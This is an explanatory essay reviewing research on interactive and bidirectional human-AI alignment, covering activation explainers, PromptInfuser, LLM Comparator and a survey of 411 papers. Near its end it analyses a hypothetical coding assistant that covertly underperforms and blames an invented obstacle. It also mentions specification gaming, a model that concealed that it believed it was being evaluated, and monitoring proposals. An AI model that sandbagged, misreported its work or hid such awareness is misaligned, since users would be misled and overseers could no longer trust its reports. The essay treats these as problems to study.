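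One of Lindsey's reasons poses a problem for the 2023 paper, in which Terry and colleagues suggested that an AI could show users its step-by-step written reasoning so that they could see how it reached an answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A user who reads the written steps of such a model may miss much of what produced the answer.

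Researchers are therefore trying to read the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models to do this. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods, which ordinary users do not have.

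Few of these techniques have reached ordinary users. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven interfaces that expose a model's internals, and counts only three as suitable for people without technical training. Two of them, Neural Transparency and its successor for longer conversations, display the personality traits a chatbot is likely to show. The third, TalkTuner, displays the demographic attributes the model has inferred about the user and lets the user change them. For example, a user whose age the chatbot has overestimated can correct it and see whether the chatbot's answers change.

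TalkTuner moves the model's activations in a particular direction, much like SMILY's concept sliders, and this can have unexpected effects in both. Huang and colleagues note that such changes can affect unrelated behaviour and work inconsistently in new situations. Models that describe activations in words may also produce made-up descriptions. Even accurate explanations may not help much, since earlier tools for explaining AI decisions often did little to reduce overreliance on AI. For now, a surrogate that describes the output accurately is probably a safer control for most users than a direct view of the model.

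### Putting a prompt into a working mock-up

Terry and his colleagues also built tools for people who design AI products. Designers had begun to write prompts, but they drew an app's screens separately and had to imagine how the two would fit together. *PromptInfuser* (Petridis, Terry and Cai, 2023) connected prompts and screens with a plugin for Figma, a program for designing screens.

Their example is a music search. The designer draws boxes for a query and a decade, then links them to places in a prompt. She also writes one sample answer, with labels such as "Artist" and "Description", so that the plugin can split the model's reply and put each part in the right box. When someone types "hip hop" and "1990s" and presses "Go", the mock-up recommends A Tribe Called Quest.

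Fourteen professional designers each spent 30 minutes making a mock-up with PromptInfuser and 30 minutes making another with Figma and a separate prompt editor. One mock-up was for a holiday search and the other for a recipe search. With the separate tools, most drew the screen first and filled it with ideal content they wrote themselves. They later replaced this with real model output, but usually from only one run. With PromptInfuser, they tried many inputs and went back and forth between the prompt and the layout.

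This exposed problems that were easy to overlook in a text editor. One designer's recipe prompt was meant to return two dishes but often returned three or four, and the extra ones appeared in the wrong box. The designer said that in the prompt editor they would have ignored the extra dishes and copied the ones they needed. Another designer typed "tastes like a memory", got a recipe for "a dish that tastes like a memory", and replaced the open text box with three boxes, two for ingredients and one for a flavour.

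Thirteen of the fourteen designers preferred PromptInfuser. On a 7-point scale, they rated it 6.21 for communicating a product idea, against 4.64 for the separate tools. They also rated it significantly higher for anticipating technical problems and interface faults. Ratings did not differ significantly for judging whether an idea was feasible or for anticipating unusual inputs. The result for unusual inputs is disappointing for a testing tool, because designers are likely to miss them. All these ratings are the designers' own opinions after a single session, and nobody checked whether their finished products had fewer faults.

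Some designers found it tiring to think about the prompt and the screen at once. One also saw little point in designing around the model's current mistakes, since a better model would soon avoid them. That was a fair objection to fixing the number of dishes. It applies less to the open text box, because the designer had also noticed that people would struggle to recall ingredients however good the model was.

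PromptInfuser fits the objectives in the interactive alignment paper quite well, although the paper does not discuss the tool. Seeing real output in place helps designers evaluate it, and replacing the text box changes how future users will specify what they want. The same group later built MobileMaker to bring prompts that combine text with other media to mobile settings. Petridis is the first author of *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (2025), and Terry and Cai are the last two.

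### Finding out why one model beats another

After retraining a model, developers need to know whether it has improved. Asking people to compare the old and new versions' answers is slow and expensive, so developers often have another LLM do it first. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for interpreting these automatic ratings. Terry was one of the paper's ten authors.

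The process begins with hundreds or thousands of prompts, which both models answer. The rating model compares each pair of answers and gives a short reason for its choice. "A is much better" counts as 1.5, "A is better" as 1, and the equivalent ratings for B are negative. Because ratings vary from run to run, developers usually repeat them and take the average. A wins if the average is above 0.3, B wins if it is below −0.3, and anything between is a tie. If four ratings out of six say "A is better" and two say "B is better", the average is

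(4 × 1 − 2 × 1) / 6 ≈ 0.33,

so A narrowly wins. If one of the four had gone the other way, the average would have been 0 and the result a tie.

Developers then get a summary such as a 56% win rate, without the reasons behind it. Many had been reading examples in spreadsheets, which are poorly suited to long texts. LLM Comparator places the answers side by side and adds charts of when, why and how the models differ. It breaks down results by type of prompt, such as coding or email. It groups the rating model's reasons into themes, such as "is more concise", and counts how often each theme favours each model. It also finds phrases one model uses far more than the other. In one case, "Here's an example" appeared 150 times in one model's answers and 3 times in the other's.

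More than 400 people at Google used the tool in its first three months, on over 1,000 comparisons. The researchers watched six of them analyse their own recent results. One participant, whose new model had done worse than the old one, noticed that the new model answered a coding question with code alone, while the old model added an explanation. The participant then filtered for coding prompts and found more cases. The old model also did better on the theme "Provide clear explanations", which supported the suspicion that a recent change had caused the problem. Another participant searched for phrases like "I'm sorry" to find questions that a model had refused to answer.

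LLM Comparator can be seen as a tool for evaluation alignment, although Terry's paper on interactive alignment does not mention it. It serves developers, who have far more output to check than any user. But it adds three LLM steps to the process, one to rate the answers, one to summarise the reasons and one to propose the themes. If the rating model favours long answers but gives clarity as the reason, the chart will convincingly but wrongly show a preference for clarity. Participants in the study knew that the rating model could be wrong. One hid its scores and guessed them from the answers before looking, a sensible precaution but practical only for a small sample. The study had no comparison group, so it shows how developers used the tool but not whether they made better decisions about which model to release.

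## Bidirectional human-AI alignment, 2024 to 2026

Terry's interactive alignment paper is mostly about how a person can correct an AI. But people also change as they use AI. They learn what it gets wrong, hand over some tasks and forget how to do others. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., June 2024), a team led by Hua Shen, then at the University of Michigan, proposed treating both changes in the AI and changes in people as alignment. They reviewed over 400 papers and sorted them into work on aligning AI to humans and work on aligning humans to AI.

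Terry is one of the review's 24 authors and one of its eight advisors. According to the appendix, he contributed arguments about the state of alignment research, framed the project's objectives, and improved its definitions and data analysis. Shen started and led the project and proposed the first version of the framework. Three "project leading advisors" were more closely involved than Terry. One of them was Meredith Ringel Morris, who co-wrote the interactive alignment paper. Savvas Petridis, who led ConstitutionMaker, helped select and label the papers.

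The review defines alignment as intended outcomes without undesirable side effects, quoting the 2023 version of Terry's paper. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) cites the review in turn and notes that an interface may also have to align the user, by showing what the AI can do. Unlike a menu that lists a program's functions, an empty chat box gives little sign of what the model does well.

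The work appeared as a position paper at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, with Terry still a co-author. In *Position*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should say explicitly what they mean by "alignment" and take account of how people and AI change each other.

### From 34,213 papers to 411

The team began with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, mainly from conferences on HCI, language processing and machine learning. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,136. From these, the researchers kept the 411 papers that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how developers can model human values or how interfaces can help people work with AI.

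Shen and twelve colleagues labelled what each paper studied. Shen read every paper and the others divided the papers among themselves, so each paper had two readers. After the team settled on its categories, two people independently labelled each paper again and agreed 78% of the time. That is respectable for such loose categories, but the figure does not correct for chance agreement, and the review's claims about neglected topics depend on these labels.

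### What should an AI be aligned with?

Shen and colleagues found that researchers often used words like "intentions" and "preferences" interchangeably. Shen's team drew on the work of the philosopher Iason Gabriel to distinguish six possible goals of alignment.

| Goal | What the AI does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | I can't spell out everything I care about |
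| Intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | I may prefer things that are bad for me |
| Desires | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Someone has to correct my actual preferences |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | My interests may conflict with other people's |
| Values | What people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it | Someone has to choose the values, and someone has to choose who chooses |

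The review defines alignment in terms of values, specifically those of many different groups rather than a single moral theory. This goes further than the definition it quotes from Terry. For example, if a shop owner asks for a misleading advert, an AI aligned with her intentions would write it, while one aligned with values might refuse.

The researchers based their list of values on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which groups values by motive, such as achievement or security. They added values that the surveyed papers had studied but the theory lacked, under the headings of usability and human-likeness. The final list has 69 values in 12 types and five broad groups. The researchers marked the values that none of the 411 papers examined, including loyalty, humility and protecting the environment.

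A gap in this list is only weak evidence that a problem is neglected. Cleanliness is also listed as a gap, but it is a value few people need a chatbot to hold. Health is marked as unstudied, even though the review cites a paper on mental health elsewhere. Loyalty and the environment may well deserve more research, but the number of papers on them can't establish that.

Schwartz's point that people rank values differently is more useful. Two people can both value honesty and kindness and still want different answers when those values conflict. Shen and colleagues warn that a model trained on pooled ratings may learn the majority's ranking and neglect everyone else's.

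### One writing assistant, two directions

The framework has two research questions for each direction. In aligning AI to humans, researchers ask which values people want an AI to have and how people express those values, and how developers can build them into the AI. In aligning humans to AI, they ask how people learn to understand and criticise AI, and how people and society change their behaviour in response to it.

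Suppose a charity worker uses an AI to draft letters to donors and wants them to be warm but never to exaggerate. She can write this as a rule or rate the drafts, which the review calls explicit feedback. The system could also learn from the drafts she throws away, which is implicit feedback. Developers could then align the AI to her by training the model on her past letters, putting her rule in the prompt, or having the model write several versions and select the best.

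Meanwhile, she learns that the assistant invents figures. She starts checking every number but lets it write the closing thank-you on its own. Her employer decides who is responsible if a false figure reaches a donor. The second direction includes these changes as well as less deliberate ones. The review cites a study by Li and colleagues in which AI assistance changed how people wrote, how well they wrote and how they saw writing.

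The two directions can interfere with each other. After six months, the charity worker may be so used to the assistant's phrasing that she rejects fewer drafts. A system that learns from rejections would then be trained as if its letters had improved, when perhaps only her standards had changed. Developers who looked only at her feedback could not tell which had happened. This seems to me a stronger case for the framework than any of its categories.

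Most of the surveyed papers used explicit feedback such as ratings, and few used implicit or simulated feedback. Researchers rarely let people customise a model while using it, as ConstitutionMaker does, and they tested models automatically far more often than with people. On the human side, many papers dealt with explanations and trust, but few dealt with teaching people general skills for using and questioning AI. Most papers also treated the AI as an assistant less capable than its user, which is no longer true for many of the tasks people give it. Researchers had done little to study how AI affects behaviour and relationships.

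The review also found that machine learning researchers mostly gather ratings and text, which they can use to train models, while HCI researchers also use sketches and locations, and interview people to find out why they behave as they do. If the charity worker gives a letter two out of five, a developer can train a model on the score. Her reason, that the letter sounded like begging, is harder to use but more helpful for deciding what to fix.

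### Three challenges for later research

The most immediate challenge is what Shen and colleagues call the "specification game", the difficulty of stating human values fully enough for an AI to follow them. They suggest using democratic procedures to agree on values for a particular society or situation, and interfaces that draw out a person's values in conversation. They also suggest algorithms that turn people's varied judgements into scores for training. One is the Bradley-Terry model, named after a different Terry. It gives each answer a score, r, and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

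P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 70% of people prefer a formal letter to a friendly one, the formal letter's score is higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. A model trained only to maximise that score would write formal letters for everybody, including the 30% who wanted friendly ones. The method therefore risks the neglect of minorities that the review warns about, unless developers fit separate scores for different groups.

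The second challenge is "dynamic co-evolution", or keeping people and AI suited to each other as both change. Shen and colleagues propose ways to update models with little data, tools that help groups check an AI's work together, and research on how people can use systems more capable than themselves without losing their jobs or sense of purpose. They also suggest forecasting how human values will change and preparing AI for those changes. That looks risky, because an assistant that adopts the charity worker's predicted taste early could help produce that taste.

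"Safeguarding co-adaptation" is the most distant of the three. An AI with more autonomy takes more of its own steps toward a goal, and some of those steps may be harmful. The proposals include breaking goals into steps that people can read and stop, training supervisors on simulated incidents, and building dashboards and automatic monitors that flag unusual behaviour. The review also suggests comparing an AI's statements with its internal activity, much as a polygraph compares a person's answers with their pulse, although polygraphs are poor at detecting lies. These are all suggestions for research, which the review does not test.

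### Does aligning people to AI mean giving way?

The review defines "aligning humans to AI" as helping people to understand, criticise and work with AI as well as adapt to it. Its examples include auditing AI systems, regulating them and deciding not to use them. When an AI performs badly, the recommended adjustment is to trust it less. The word "to" can make the phrase sound like a demand that people fit themselves around machines. The 2025 abstract has "with" instead, which sounds less like such a demand.

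The definition only partly resolves the worry. One of the review's goals is to adapt people and society to the latest advances in AI, which takes those advances as given. The framework also has no test for telling good adaptation from bad. When the charity worker learns to check figures, she becomes better at her job. If she stops writing about complicated projects because the assistant describes them badly, she lets its limits determine what donors hear. Both are behavioural adaptations to AI, and deciding which is good requires a judgement about her goals.

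Aligning AI to humans has a target in human values, though that target is disputed. The review doesn't specify a state that people should reach in relation to AI, so "alignment" of humans to AI is closer to an umbrella term for education, critical thinking, design and policy.

The framework is so broad, including copyright, misinformation, job losses and AI tutors, that it is hard to think of a study of people and AI outside it. The boundary between its two directions is also unclear. The review lists users steering a model with prompts under aligning AI to humans, but it places both Terry's interactive alignment paper and AI Chains under aligning humans to AI, as examples of how people collaborate with an assistant. The framework as a whole would give a researcher little help in choosing a project. It is more useful for spotting what a single study leaves out, such as whether people's standards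 changed while a model was learning from them.

The sample also limits the findings. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they drew mainly on computing research and did not try to cover everything. They focused on language models and excluded work purely on images, audio or video, as well as research on art and design, so they would probably have left out tools like SMILY and Cococo. They considered mainly work in English, and they excluded studies without interaction between people and AI, which removed some technical safety research. A topic that looks neglected in these 411 papers may be well studied in psychology or in work published since January 2024.

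### Workshops and newer work

The framework has attracted a community. Shen, Ma and colleagues (*Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, 2025) organised a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, on training methods that let AI adapt as people's values and circumstances change. It received more than 100 submissions. The same spring, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (*Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, 2025) ran a special interest group at CHI, the main HCI conference, which filled its room with over 100 people. Terry is not listed as an organiser of either event, but Michael Xieyang Liu, who led Gensors, and Tongshuang Wu, who led AI Chains, are listed for both.

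Neither Terry nor Liu is among the eleven organisers of the follow-up planned for CHI in Barcelona in April 2026. The proposal, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), gives interactive alignment a larger place. One of its four themes is interfaces that let people steer, criticise and create with AI while keeping their agency. Another is how to measure alignment in technical and social terms, including effects on trust and collective well-being. Measurement is a sensible priority because the review had offered few ways to tell whether mutual adaptation was going well.

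Other work from 2026 addresses smaller versions of these problems. Lee and Kahng's system saves each failure as a test for later prompts, which lets a person's requirements and the AI's instructions develop together. The saved tests also record what the person once considered a failure. With such a record, the charity worker could check whether the letters had improved or she had merely stopped objecting.

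### Who aligns the AI, and against what

Terry's approach differs from most technical alignment research in who does the work, when they do it and what they are trying to prevent.

| Approach | Who does the aligning | When | Failures it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment research | Mostly developers | Mostly in training, with monitoring afterwards | Badly specified goals, specification gaming, deception, power-seeking |
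| Interactive alignment | The user | During a task | Misread requests, unsuitable methods, results that are hard to check |
| Bidirectional alignment | Developers, users and institutions | Over months or years | All of these, plus misplaced trust and unexamined social change |

Technical researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which means giving a system the right goal, and inner alignment, which means making sure the system reliably adopts that goal. Specification alignment resembles outer alignment at the scale of a single request. Nothing in Terry's framework corresponds closely to inner alignment, because a user cannot change what a model has learned to pursue.

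Besides deception, Terry and colleagues largely leave aside specification gaming, in which a system exploits a loophole in its stated goal. For example, a model rewarded for human approval may learn to produce work that only looks good. Omitting this problem keeps their paper focused, but it can also affect users who check a result by whether it looks right.

Their ideas about evaluation nevertheless borrow from technical research, where developers also need people to judge work that is too hard for them to check alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case. Researchers hope that a person can recognise a flaw when an opponent points it out, even if they could not have found it themselves. In recursive reward modelling, people first train AI systems on tasks they can judge, then use those systems to help judge harder tasks, and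 repeat. Researchers designed both methods to produce better training signals, but an interface could offer similar help to someone who needs to know whether a piece of code works.

Both methods help people find faults in what an AI has produced. They are less suited to an AI that quietly does less than it could. For example, a coding assistant might find a working solution, abandon it, hand over a weaker program and blame a made-up obstacle.

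A user could verify every line of such an answer and still not know that a better one was available. Developers could look for such behaviour by giving a model many matched tasks and comparing the results, but someone with a single task cannot. Seeing the model's process might help if the user noticed the model dropping a solution that worked, but an obstacle the model had invented would look like an ordinary difficulty. An open refusal would be more useful because the user could then argue, change the request or go elsewhere.

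Covert underperformance of this kind would be a particular problem for the idea that people should adapt to AI. A user who is told of an invented obstacle concludes that the model cannot do the task, and may stop asking. She has adjusted her expectations, as the framework recommends, but on the basis of false evidence.
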